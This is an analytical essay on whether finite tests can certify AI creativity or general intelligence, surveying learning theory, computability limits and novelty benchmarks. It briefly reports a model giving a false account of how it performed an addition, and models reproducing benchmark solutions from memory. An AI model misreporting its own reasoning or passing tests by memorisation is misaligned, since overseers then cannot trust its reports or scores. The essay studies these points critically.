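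In the same interview, he said that language models had perhaps doubled his writing speed and were going in a great direction, but one "almost the opposite" of the direction of AGI. That December, he told Colwell (2025), in *David Deutsch*, that the field was nowhere near AGI, and he compared people who see human thinking in chatbots to people who see it in their pets. Both interviews came before the mathematical results of 2026.

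Yet David Deutsch has accepted that a result could persuade him that an AI is generally intelligent. In an exchange that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described a future model that worked out quantum gravity, the long-sought theory that would unite gravity with quantum physics. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing if the model could also explain why it picked the problem and how it reached the solution. He said that we know people are general intelligences by "telling their story", and that human thinking is above all about choosing motivations.

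This fits awkwardly with his demand for a theory, because a solution and a story are both outputs. The best way to reconcile them is probably to consider the training data. Nobody has a working theory of quantum gravity, so the data could not have contained one, which mostly removes the usual doubt about where the knowledge came from. The story is weaker evidence, because models are trained on many scientists' memoirs and could write a plausible one about a discovery made in some other way.

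We also may not need a theory to recognise the ability. People used willow bark for pain long before any chemist could explain why it worked. Deutsch partly concedes this, since he shares Turing's expectation that we will know an AGI when we see one. His stronger point is that without a theory we cannot say how far the ability extends, which we would need to know to certify it. By his standard, the unit distance counterexample falls short in at least one respect, because people had chosen the problem.

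Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test that controls what the model is given. As Albergotti (2026) describes it in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, the test is whether a model given only the evidence available to Einstein could rediscover relativity. The answer in June 2026 was "probably not". Like Mappouras's plan to train a model on music from before 1800, the test would let an examiner know what the model had learned from. It would need to be run with great care, since a single later textbook in the training data could reveal the answer.

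### Evidence about process today

Caterina Moruzzi (2020), in *Measuring creativity*, has tried to turn the process into a score:

C ∝ N + D + V + E.

Creativity (C) rises with naivety (N), meaning lack of earlier exposure to the situation; the novelty and distance of the connections the system makes (D); the system's ability to evaluate its own work (V); and efficiency (E). V is included because of an example from Gaut, in which a chimp splashes paint on paper and the trainer takes the paper away when it looks good. The chimp would otherwise have kept going and made a mess, so the picture succeeds because of the trainer's judgement.

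The formula has the same fault Kim and Runco found in adding novelty to usefulness. A system that cannot evaluate its work can make up for it with high scores elsewhere, so the chimp might still do quite well. Naivety is also hard to establish for a model trained on much of the web. But the formula at least gives an examiner things to look for, mainly in three places.

The easiest evidence of process to obtain is the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer. Franceschelli and Musolesi stress that a model generates this text as it does any other, by predicting what comes next, so it isn't a recording of the computation. It can still be informative. Gemini's reasoning showed that it was familiar with ARC-AGI's colour code, and Opus 4.7's showed that it was working towards the wrong target. In both cases, testers could compare specific details in the text with the puzzle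 or the game, which they can't do with a model's general claim to have had an original idea.

A second check is to search the training data for the output. A close copy would be strong evidence that the output isn't original. Failing to find one is weaker evidence of originality, because the same idea may appear in other words or another language. Outsiders usually can't search the training data of commercial models.

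The third is the activity inside the network. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The trace is encouraging for the study of internal activity, but the model's false account of a two-digit addition casts doubt on Deutsch's story, and a research proof is far more complicated. Even a complete trace would not solve Deutsch's problem, because nobody knows which pattern of activity would count as creative.

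A log of the system's actions may be more useful for now. The harness, the software that runs the model, can record every search, file, program and failed attempt without relying on the model's description of them. The log can show whether the system opened a paper that contained the key idea, whether a person gave it a hint, and who evaluated the results. If a company runs a model a thousand times and its staff pick out the one good result, the staff have done the evaluating, and the published result alone would not reveal that.

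## The case that no finite test can certify creativity

A certificate concerns what a system will do after it is assessed, which even a complete log of its past actions does not cover. Sceptics of certification argue that no finite record, whether of scores, outputs or internal steps, can justify a claim about work that nobody can describe in advance.

Whether a finite test can certify creativity depends on the exact claim. Formal learning theory sorts claims by what observations can establish about them. It grew out of work by Hilary Putnam and Mark Gold in the 1960s, and Kevin Kelly later developed it.

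### Three claims and what would settle them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Learning Theory* (2002) uses ravens to explain verifiable and refutable claims. A claim is verifiable if, whenever it is true, a finite number of observations will eventually prove it, and refutable if, whenever it is false, a finite number will eventually disprove it. "Some raven is not black" is verifiable but not refutable, because one white raven proves it but no number of black ravens disproves it. "All ravens are black" is refutable but not verifiable, because one white raven disproves it but no number of black ravens proves it.

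Now take three things that someone might claim about an AI system.

A single case is enough to show that an AI system has produced something new and useful. The counterexample to the unit distance conjecture is such a case, and it remains one whatever the system does later.

One failure can refute the claim that a system can produce good new work in every field, but no finite number of successes can prove it. A system that succeeds in number theory, catalyst design and songwriting may fail at choreography, and one that succeeds in three hundred fields may still fail in the next. This argument assumes that the list of fields is endless. If there were exactly forty, an examiner could test them all. It also assumes an agreed definition of failure, such as a month's work without a good result. Without a time limit, a defender can always say that the system would have succeeded with more time.

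No finite record can prove or disprove the claim that a system will never stop producing new work. A system might publish a good new theorem every year until 2060 and then stop. Another might produce nothing new for ten years and start again in the eleventh.

The last claim, that the system will never stop producing new work, is harder to test than the others even if the examiner has unlimited time. Someone who assumes that all ravens are black until a counterexample turns up will eventually settle on the right answer, though without ever knowing that it is final. The same policy works for "every field", but no policy works for "never stop". A system could defeat any examiner by producing new work until the examiner announces that it will never stop, repeating itself until the examiner announces that it has stopped, and then starting again. If the examiner settles on a verdict, the system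 makes that verdict false by carrying on as it is. If the examiner keeps changing the verdict, the system keeps returning to new work forever, so the claim is true but the examiner never settles on it.

| Claim | Can a finite record prove it? | Can a finite record disprove it? | Can an examiner settle on the right answer eventually? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has produced something new and useful | Yes | Yes, if the record is complete | Yes |
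| It can do so in every field | No | Yes | Yes, but without knowing when |
| It will never stop doing so | No | No | No |

### A formal definition of open-endedness

One definition that AI researchers use includes a claim about never stopping. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds the sequence of things it produces both novel and learnable. They argue that any superhuman AI would need this property.

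The system produces artefacts numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An observer who has seen the first t of them predicts artefact T, and ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is. E stands for the average over chance, ∀ for "for every" and ∃ for "there is at least one". The system is novel if

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)],

and learnable if

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

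Under the first condition, if an observer stops learning at any moment, every later artefact must eventually be followed by another that the observer would find harder to predict. Under the second, for any artefact, an observer who has seen more of the earlier ones must predict it better than an observer who has seen fewer.

In an example from the paper, the artefacts are a research laboratory's publications and the observer is a student at another laboratory. A student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading each paper helps the student predict the next. A television that shows random noise fails the first condition, because once the observer has learned the odds of each pixel, nothing on the screen gets harder to predict. If somebody keeps switching it to arbitrary new channels, it fails the second,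 because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

Suppose a log holds 1,000 artefacts. The novelty condition requires a harder artefact after number 1,000, which the log does not contain. A longer log would not help, since every log has a last entry. The log does not refute novelty either, because the harder artefact might be number 1,001. Novelty therefore has the same logical form as "it will never stop". Learnability contains only "for every", so, like the claim about ravens, it can be refuted by one clear exception but not proved by any number of confirmations. Even a single comparison involves averages, which Hughes and colleagues would estimate by observing identical copies of the system.

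The novelty condition is also weaker than it looks, because increases too small for any observer to notice can satisfy it. If the average error for artefact T is 1 − 1/T, the sequence satisfies the condition forever, but the error rises only from 0.999 for artefact 1,000 to about 0.999001 for the next.

Hughes and colleagues also define a finite version that covers only the period up to a time horizon. Their example is AdA, an agent trained on a vast range of simulated tasks, whose behaviour stops becoming more novel after about a month of training. The idea is sensible, but cutting the novelty formula off at the horizon doesn't work, because the last artefact before it would still need a harder successor. They also suggest a weaker condition, which is more useful to an examiner. It allows exceptions to learnability as long as their probability stays below a small number δ, and they think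 novelty could be relaxed in a similar way. An examiner could test such a condition over the next 500 artefacts, for example.

The examiner would also have to specify the observer. A mouse might find a series of aircraft designs novel but learn nothing from them, while an alien engineer might understand every design and find none of them new. Hughes and colleagues reply that the definition becomes objective once somebody specifies the observer. This is true of each comparison in the formulas, but the examiner would still have infinitely many comparisons to make.

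### Limits on checking programs

A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 limits what an examiner can prove about a program's behavior from its code, without a record of what it has done. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes, rather than how it is written, that some programs have and others lack. Rice proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. This includes programs that can use unlimited memory and time.

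Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will at some point print a sentence found in no book in the British Library. For any program P, we can build a second program, Q, that runs P without showing its output and prints such a sentence if P ever finishes. Q prints the sentence exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine, for every P, whether it finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

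For novelty, this means that no universal checker can read a system's code and determine whether it will ever produce something outside a given reference set. Genin and Kelly (2017) point out in *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* that someone watching an unknown program can verify that it will halt but not that it never will. Similarly, an observer can verify that a system goes beyond the reference set by seeing it happen, but no amount of watching proves that it never will.

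Ammon (2010), in *Informal Concepts in Machines*, gives a short proof of a related result, that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary program answers every input. Suppose one could. We could then go through all programs that take and return whole numbers, keep those that always answer, and list them as f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on. Now define

g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1.

This program always returns an answer, so it must be on the list, say in place k. But then g(k) would equal both fₖ(k) and fₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible. The proof also gives a way to produce something new, since a g built this way from any such list differs from everything on it. Ammon calls machines creative if they can keep doing this. They don't meet the usual definition, which also requires usefulness, because adding 1 gives no reason to expect a useful result.

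Most examiners never see the code and can only ask questions. In *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet and Virtual Reality*, Neumann, Reichenberger and Ziegler (2009) proved that an examiner whose questions depend only on the answers so far can never be certain, after a finite conversation, whether a finite-state machine or a more powerful device is answering. A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states, like the controller of a washing machine. Somebody could store the whole conversation in a large enough one, much as Block's programmers filled their list, and a more powerful device can imitate any finite-state machine. The result holds however clever the examiner is, but it assumes that the examiner wants certainty and has no information about the machine's size.

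### Limits on proving novelty

In the early 1970s, the mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved a limit that applies to single outputs. The limit concerns a string's algorithmic complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because no description of it is much shorter than the list of results. Such a string is called incompressible.

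Incompressible strings are common. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ʳ programs shorter than n − r bits, so fewer than one string in 2ʳ can be shortened by more than r bits. Fewer than one in a thousand, for example, can be shortened by more than 10 bits.

Chaitin proved that we can nevertheless hardly ever show that a particular string is incompressible. His result covers every formal system that proves nothing false and whose axioms and rules a program can apply. Each such system has a limit L, and the system cannot prove of any particular string that its complexity is greater than L.

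The reason resembles the puzzle about "the smallest number that nobody can describe in ten words". Suppose a program goes through all the system's proofs in order, stops at the first one showing that some string has a complexity above one million bits, and prints that string. The program might take up 10,000 bits, including the axioms and the number one million. If it ever found such a proof, it would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is impossible for a program of 10,000 bits, so the system contains no such proof.

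This can be applied to novelty, where a natural measure of how much a work adds is the length of the shortest program that takes the whole reference set as input and outputs the work. A short program that does this proves that the work adds little, but nobody can prove that a work adds more than a fixed amount, because that would require proving that no short program exists. A certifier could honestly state only that nobody had found one yet.

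Chaitin's theorem limits what can be proved about algorithmic complexity, which is not a good measure of creativity. It gives the highest scores to sequences of coin tosses and low scores to some of the results that people admire most. For example, a short program that searches through all possible proofs would eventually print a refutation of the unit distance conjecture, so by this measure the refutation adds almost nothing to the axioms of mathematics. The theorem does not limit what experts can establish about novelty in the ordinary sense, such as whether anyone had published the idea before.

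### Open-ended evolution and undecidability

Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, connect limits of this kind to systems that keep producing new things. They model an organism or a program as a system that moves from state to state by a fixed rule, in surroundings that may also change. They call the system adapted at a given moment if a short program can compute the surroundings from its state.

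In their basic definition, evolution is open-ended if every state is eventually followed by a more complex one. A program that counts 1, 2, 3, ... meets this condition when complexity means algorithmic complexity. They therefore define *strong* open-ended evolution, which also requires that complexity not drop significantly along the way. They also use measures that give random strings a low score, such as sophistication, which is roughly the length of the part of a string's shortest description that captures its pattern, leaving out the random part.

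A mathematical proof shows that if a system's adapted states exhibit strong open-ended evolution, no algorithm can compute when those states occur. If an algorithm could list the times, then "the state at the nth time on the list" would describe every adapted state. The pattern in that description is the algorithm, whose length doesn't grow with n. Complexity would therefore keep falling back to a low level, which the definition of strong open-ended evolution forbids. Also, any algorithm can identify only a limited number of the adapted states.

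If an automatic test could recognise every adapted state as it arose, an examiner could list them all by running the system and applying the test. The adapted states of a strongly open-ended system cannot be listed this way, so no such test exists for it. A developer who supplied one would have shown that the system was not strongly open-ended.

Existing AI does not fully meet the assumptions behind this result, which concerns deterministic systems with infinitely many possible states. Every computer has a finite memory. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues' example of strong open-ended evolution, adapted from a model of Chaitin's, could not run on a computer because it requires a solution to the halting problem. They have shown what strong open-ended evolution would require, but not that any machine we could build would achieve it.

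### From passing tests to general ability

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, makes a simpler objection to tests. A generally intelligent system would pass a given test, but concluding that a system is generally intelligent because it passed is a logical fallacy called affirming the consequent. The system may have used a general method or one that works only for that test, and the pass doesn't show which, just as missing cookies don't show who took them.

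Roitblat illustrates the difference with a chessboard missing two opposite corners. The problem is whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. A computer could try every arrangement and find that none works. A person might notice that each domino covers one square of each colour, but the missing corners were the same colour, so the board no longer has equal numbers of each. Both methods give the right answer, but only the second shows at once that the same is true of much larger boards.

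He adds that benchmarks include only questions with known answers, whereas general intelligence includes the ability to innovate in ways nobody anticipated. He concludes that no set of benchmarks could demonstrate general intelligence.

Roitblat is right that a pass does not prove how a system succeeded, but nearly all scientific evidence falls short of proof. A pass can still strongly favour one explanation if it would be unlikely under the others. Suppose a system with a general method would pass a test 90 per cent of the time, and one that had only memorised similar problems would pass 5 per cent of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds in favour of the general method by 18. If we had thought memorising nine times as likely before the test, we should now think the general method twice as likely. With the chessboard, the examiner could ask about a board a hundred times as wide, where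 trying every arrangement would be hopeless. Roitblat himself calls for experiments to determine whether a competence is general.

His claim about known answers is also out of date. He wrote that models at the time could repeat insights that people had published but could not solve insight problems whose answers nobody knew. The unit distance counterexample answered such a problem. His other complaint, that people supply the problem, the training data and the model's design, still applies to that result, but it concerns who deserves the credit and who set the goal.

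Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go much further in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, arguing that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. Their argument depends on the idea of a non-ergodic process, in which the average over many possible histories differs from the average over time within a single history.

The argument draws on an example from economics. Each round of a game multiplies a gambler's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90. After 50 wins and 50 losses, that player has about 50 cents, while the average over all possible players after 100 rounds is about $13,000 because of a few extremely lucky ones.

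The standard guarantees in machine learning assume that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems, so the future will always differ from any sample of the past. They conclude that nobody can obtain the mathematical models a generally intelligent machine would need.

This argument moves too quickly from the lack of a guarantee to the lack of an ability. A model can do well on new data without a theorem that guarantees it. Some non-ergodic processes can also be modeled, since a few lines of arithmetic describe the gamble completely. Landgrebe and Smith answer that real complex systems lack the regularity of this simple example. But they also say that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, so such processes do not rule out intelligence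 by themselves. Their remaining claim is that nobody can model the whole brain mathematically. Even if that is true, it shows that machines cannot match people only if matching them requires reproducing the brain.

Landgrebe and Smith support their case with faults in benchmarks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering. It had audited 138 problems that a strong model had not consistently solved and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this proves their thesis. Flawed tests weaken the evidence that machines have general intelligence, but do not show that machines cannot have it.

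The classification of claims explains why they had to concede this. "No machine will ever be generally intelligent" has the same form as "all ravens are black". One generally intelligent machine would refute it. Proving it would require a theoretical argument, because no number of poor machines or bad tests would be enough.

Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction that machines will fail when evaluators keep supplying new material absent from the training data. The private games in ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close to such a test, and GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on them when it could keep its reasoning between moves. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that a small game with fixed rules is not a complex system in their sense, but they would then need to say which test would count.

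### How far the arguments reach

Requiring certainty would rule out far more than certificates of creativity. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, points out that whoever checks a proof must also be checked, and so must the next checker, so confidence can grow but never become complete. He applies this to both mathematics and software. People reasonably go on using mathematics, so an examiner who accepts a small risk of error is doing nothing unusual.

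Defenders of testing also reply, correctly, that Rice's theorem rules out a general method for all programs, while an examiner has to judge only one. It is easy to prove, for example, that a program that prints 1, 2, 3 and so on, with unlimited memory, will eventually print a number found in no library. Engineers prove useful facts about particular programs too. But nobody has a comparable proof that a particular language model will produce good new work, although the theorem does not forbid one.

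A similar reply is that real models are finite. Neumann and colleagues note that their problem becomes decidable once the examiner knows an upper limit on the number of states. This helps very little in practice, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can receive 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens each, and no examiner could try more than a tiny fraction of them.

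A deterministic computer with a fixed memory and no outside input cannot be creative for ever, because it has a limited number of states and must eventually return to an earlier one and repeat itself. This argument does not apply to an AI system that reads new papers and can add to its memory, but no buyer needs a system to be creative for ever.

We rely on driving tests to justify conclusions about untested cases, but that supports certifying a language model by finite tests less than it first seems. Examiners know a good deal about how earlier candidates turned out, and people resemble one another more than a model resembles any of them. Roitblat gives the example of vocabulary tests, where the number of words a child knows is some evidence of the child's intelligence, whereas a model's designers decide its vocabulary.

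Human institutions are also cautious about certifying creativity. A doctorate normally certifies that someone *has made* an original contribution, which a single example can establish, but no university certifies that its graduates will keep making them.

The most effective reply is to claim less. Anyone can check the claim "This system will solve at least 30 of the next 100 problems in this series within a week each" in less than two years, even one problem at a time. To issue a certificate beforehand, an examiner has to infer the result from a sample, and Genin and Kelly show which claims about probabilities allow this. No number of tosses can establish that a coin is exactly fair, because a very slightly biased coin would produce almost the same results. But if the true chance of heads is above 40 per cent, enough tosses will very probably show it, and the examiner can keep the risk of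 a false verdict as low as desired. An examiner should therefore certify that a system's success rate is above some figure, not that it equals an exact figure.

None of the theorems rules out a claim like this, but the claim assumes that the system stays the same and that future problems come from the same source as the sample. Landgrebe and Smith's point about changing conditions matters most here, because the problems on which people most want creative work are often unlike any in the sample.

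## Whether novelty can be measured

A system that solves 30 of the next 100 problems may do it with textbook methods, so certifying creative work also requires a measure of novelty. Such measures exist, and some are precise, but to use one, somebody must first choose three things: a reference set of earlier work, a distance (a rule for how far the output lies from that work), and a level of detail, which determines when two things count as the same.

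*AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) scores descriptions of imagined creatures from other planets by counting how many of ten biological features differ in kind from those of Earth animals. Suppose a model describes a thinking ocean that covers its whole planet and has no head, limbs, eyes, skin, brain or symmetry. The ocean would score at least 6, because it differs in symmetry, senses, movement, body plan, covering and cognition. The 100 people who tried the task averaged 1.93.

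The same creature is not new compared with earlier science fiction, because Stanisław Lem's 1961 novel *Solaris* is about a planet with a thinking ocean. Both judgments are correct, but a film producer looking for a new plot would care only about the comparison with Lem.

Changing the level of detail at which we compare can reverse the verdict again. Compared sentence by sentence with Lem's novel, the description is new unless the model copied his wording, but its central idea is 65 years old. If the model's ocean is made of ammonia, somebody also has to decide how much further that puts the description from the novel.

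### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, included the reference set in his definitions. He calls it the inspiring set, I, and it contains the examples that influenced the making of the program, whether the programmer had them in mind or the program works from them directly. The program produces a set of results, R, and people rate each result from 0 to 1 for typicality (whether it is recognisably a poem, a joke or a melody) and for value (whether it is a good one).

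Ritchie lists 18 criteria, each met when some quantity exceeds a threshold. Three of these quantities illustrate the idea. In them, |X| is the number of items in X, and R − I is the set of results that are not in the inspiring set.

- Replication: |I ∩ R| / |I|
- Innovation: 1 − |I ∩ R| / |R|
- Good departures: the share of R − I that people rate as both valuable and untypical

Suppose a programmer builds a limerick generator from 20 limericks, and it prints 50, including 10 of the original 20. Replication is 10/20, or 0.5, and innovation is 1 − 10/50, or 0.8. If people find that 4 of the 40 new limericks are good and break with the form, the share of good departures is 4/40, or 0.1. An ordinary limerick about a new subject would raise innovation but not the share of good departures, because it is absent from the examples but typical of the genre.

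The choice of thresholds strongly affects the results. Pablo Gervás applied the criteria to his program WASP, which wrote Spanish verses with a single 16th-century sonnet as its inspiring set, and volunteers rated 168 of them. With every threshold at 0.7, 12 per cent of the untypical verses counted as good. Lowering only the quality threshold to 0.3 raised the figure to 45 per cent, while setting every threshold to 0.5 reduced it to zero. No verse exactly matched anything in the inspiring set, so the program got a perfect score for innovation. Gervás observed that near-copies should also count against a program, but exact matching misses them.

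If the reference set is empty, every output counts as new. In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, Ventura imagines a program that fills a grid with random black and white pixels until the result closely matches a picture chosen at random from the web. The program would take absurdly long, but all its output would be recognisable. Ventura gives it an empty inspiring set because no examples guide its search, and it passes all three criteria that still apply to it. Yet the closer the required match, the more nearly each output is a black-and-white copy of a web picture, and the program's novelty would fall to zero if the web were the reference set.

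Ritchie offers the criteria as a repertoire from which an assessor can choose, not as a checklist that adds up to a verdict. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001) thought such measures more useful for designing a program than for assessing a finished one. They also suggested removing part of a program's input knowledge to see which good results disappear. If only copies of known work disappear, the programmer had probably put that knowledge in to reproduce them. For a language model, this experiment would mean retraining it without some of its data, which is possible but expensive.

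### Rarity, variety and features

The nearest thing a language model has to an inspiring set is its training text. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measure novelty as the share of four-word sequences in a text that do not occur in the Pile, a large public collection of training text from 2020. They tested 26 models whose parameters anyone can download on 15 benchmarks. In one set of creative-writing tasks, roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the sequences in both the prompts and the answers were absent from the Pile.

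The measure is easy to compute and anyone can repeat it, but it depends more on wording than on ideas. A ten-word sentence contains seven four-word sequences, and replacing the fifth word changes four of them, so a single synonym can raise the novelty score of a sentence copied from the Pile from 0 to 57 per cent. The score also depends on when the collection was made, because a dull sentence about an event in 2025 will probably contain sequences that nobody had written by 2020.

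Wang and colleagues combine rarity with a separate score for quality and find that most techniques for making models more creative raise the rarity of the output without consistently improving quality on the rarest material. They also point out a conflict in earlier research. Studies that compare model output with web text report that larger models are more novel, while studies that compare a model's answers with one another report that larger models are less diverse. Both findings can be right, because a large model may word an answer in a way that no web page does and then word it much the same way every time.

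*Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* relies entirely on comparison among a model's own answers. At each step of a solution, the model writes ten possible continuations, and a program groups those that mean the same. If P(c) is the probability of group c, the score is the semantic entropy,

H = −Σ P(c) log P(c).

Semantic entropy is 0 when ten continuations share one meaning, 0.69 when they split evenly between two meanings, and 2.30 when all ten differ in meaning. Paraphrases count as one meaning, so rewording does not raise the score. On 50 practical problems, semantic entropy agreed moderately well with people's judgements of which model had the broader ideas (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and more closely than four other measures of diversity did.

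Without an outside reference set, however, a model that spreads its answers evenly over ten clichés gets the maximum score. Semantic entropy was also first used to detect false statements by models, on the assumption that widely varying answers to a factual question are probably unreliable. A high score can therefore indicate either a wide range of ideas or unreliable answers.

*GENIE* (2026) measures a story's novelty against a reference set that the user must specify, with separate scores for characters, perspective, plot, setting, social atmosphere and style. One language model writes questions about these features, such as where the story takes place. Another answers them for the new story and every reference story, then rates how similar the new story's answers are to each reference story's. Plot novelty, for example, is the average of 1 − similarity across all plot questions and reference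 stories.

To test the measure, the GENIE team had models paraphrase 100 stories and also rewrite them, changing one feature at a time. A measure of new content should give a different score when a feature changes, but not when a story is only paraphrased. The team compared GENIE with several older measures, including the Creativity Index, which is based on overlap with existing text, and NoveltyBench, which groups answers that would be equally useful to a reader. The table gives the change in each score, in standard deviations.

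| Measure | New plot | New setting | Same content, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GENIE | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Creativity Index | 0.93 | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| NoveltyBench | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.69 |

Scores on both older measures changed more in response to a paraphrase than to a new plot. The comparison is somewhat unfair to NoveltyBench, which was designed for short answers. GENIE did much better, but its reference set in this test was 3,404 stories by 21 language models, and a plot that is unusual among those may be common in published fiction.

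### Departures from Earth animals

AlienBench has the clearest reference set of any of these measures. Its task comes from the psychologist Thomas Ward, who found in 1994 that people asked to invent an alien mostly give it the basic features of Earth animals. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen gave the task to ten models, and three judge models decided whether each creature departed from the Earth default on each of ten features. Rolling counts as a departure, but having six legs does not, because the creature still walks on legs. The judges agreed closely (0.91, where 1 is perfect).

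On the prompt that people also received, the models' average scores ranged from 2.16 for GPT-6 Luna to 6.88 for Ministral 3 14B, all above the human average of 1.93. This doesn't show that models are more imaginative, because longer descriptions tend to score higher, since a feature left out of a description scores zero. Also, the human participants were crowd workers who were paid about £6 an hour and typically spent 11 minutes.

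The prompt also asked only for a creature on an alien planet, not an unusual one. When another prompt asked for a creature as different as possible from anything on Earth, GPT-6 Luna's score rose from 2.16 to 8.82, and no model scored below 8.68. The human participants were not given that instruction. The score on the plain prompt seems to reflect what a person or model does by default, which is weak evidence about what either could do. Small changes in the wording of the plain prompt also moved models' scores by a median of 1.21 points.

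Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen suggest that some of the models' departures may come from science fiction in their training data. But Ward found that professional science-fiction writers also kept most of the features of Earth animals, so a model that imitated the average science-fiction alien would not score 7. A model that did score 7 could still be drawing on stranger aliens, such as Lem's ocean, and the score does not show whether it remembered a creature or invented one.

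### New values and new variables

The level of detail can matter as much as the reference set. *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, from September 2026, tested six models on improving a program that trains a small language model. Each model made 100 attempts, each time changing the program's code, running the training and keeping the change if the result improved.

The researchers counted new ideas at two levels of detail. At the finer level, an idea was new if the model had not already set the same variables to the same values. At the coarser level, it was new only if the model had not already changed that variable or combination of variables. For example, if a model first sets the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to 0.003 and later to 0.004, that counts as two new ideas at the finer level and one at the coarser level.

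| Model | New by exact change | New by variable changed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 96% | 48% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91% | 40% |
| GLM-5.2 | 90% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 22% |

GPT-5.5 ties for first place in one column and comes last in the other. This is because it usually kept adjusting whatever it had adjusted last, at one point 13 times in a row, according to the log of its attempts. A certificate could therefore accurately report either 96 or 22 per cent novel ideas, depending on which column it used.

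The researchers favour the coarser count because higher counts go with better results. Ideas that involved a new variable or combination made up 37 per cent of attempts but produced 63 per cent of the total improvement. Across the six models, the coarser count correlated with final improvement at 0.79, though with so few models this could still be chance (p = 0.063). Timing could also explain part of the pattern. Early in a run, nearly every variable is untried and the program is easiest to improve, so new variables and large gains would coincide even if breadth did not help.

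Both counts compare an idea only with the model's earlier attempts in the same run, so an idea from a standard textbook can count as new at either level. A further score was meant to measure novelty against outside knowledge, and it was between 85 and 94 per cent for the four models whose reasoning was available. But an idea counted as new unless the model's reasoning cited a specific source and stayed within what that source supported. An idea taken from existing work would therefore still count as new if the reasoning didn't cite the source.

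### Language models as judges of novelty

Research ideas have no list of variables to count, so teams that build idea-generating systems usually have a language model judge how novel the ideas are. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the Hebrew University and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tested whether such judges can be trusted.

The papers were submissions to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. A model found the passages in which reviewers praised or disputed a paper's originality. A paper went into the novel group if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with a rating in the top tenth of its area. Papers in the other group met the opposite conditions. The judges saw only abstracts with the experimental results removed.

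In a second version, Sternlicht and colleagues replaced the unoriginal papers with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written in a single pass. They assumed that these ideas were less novel than the best human papers. A computer science professor compared 30 pairs without knowing which idea was which, and chose the human idea every time. The best judge model had got 25 of those pairs wrong.

Six judge models rated the human papers one at a time and scored between 61 and 81 out of 100 on a measure that weights both groups equally. That is poor for papers taken from the two extremes of novelty, and papers that divide reviewers would presumably be harder. The scores may also overstate how well the judges recognise novelty, because the novel papers were the highest rated and a judge could get some credit for recognising good papers.

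The judges were especially unstable when they had to choose between two ideas. In one version of the instructions, the researchers told the judge that reviewers at a top conference had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one. In another, they did not mention the reviewers. On pairs that included a machine-written idea, leaving them out cut GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points, to below 50 per cent, and changed its verdict on 55.8 per cent of the pairs. The changed verdicts show instability even if some of the labels are wrong, because two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be right.

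Giving the judges related papers to read helped less than one would expect. In one case, a judge had correctly called an idea novel, but after receiving papers on each of its two components, dismissed it as a direct combination of existing ingredients. In another case, a judge had recognised an unoriginal idea as a broad composition of known parts, but called it novel after reading papers that did not combine them in that way. Both errors seem to depend on whether the judge assessed the parts, which are old in both ideas, or the combination, which may be new. The standard instructions warned against giving credit for trivial combinations, but the judge still had to decide which combinations were trivial.

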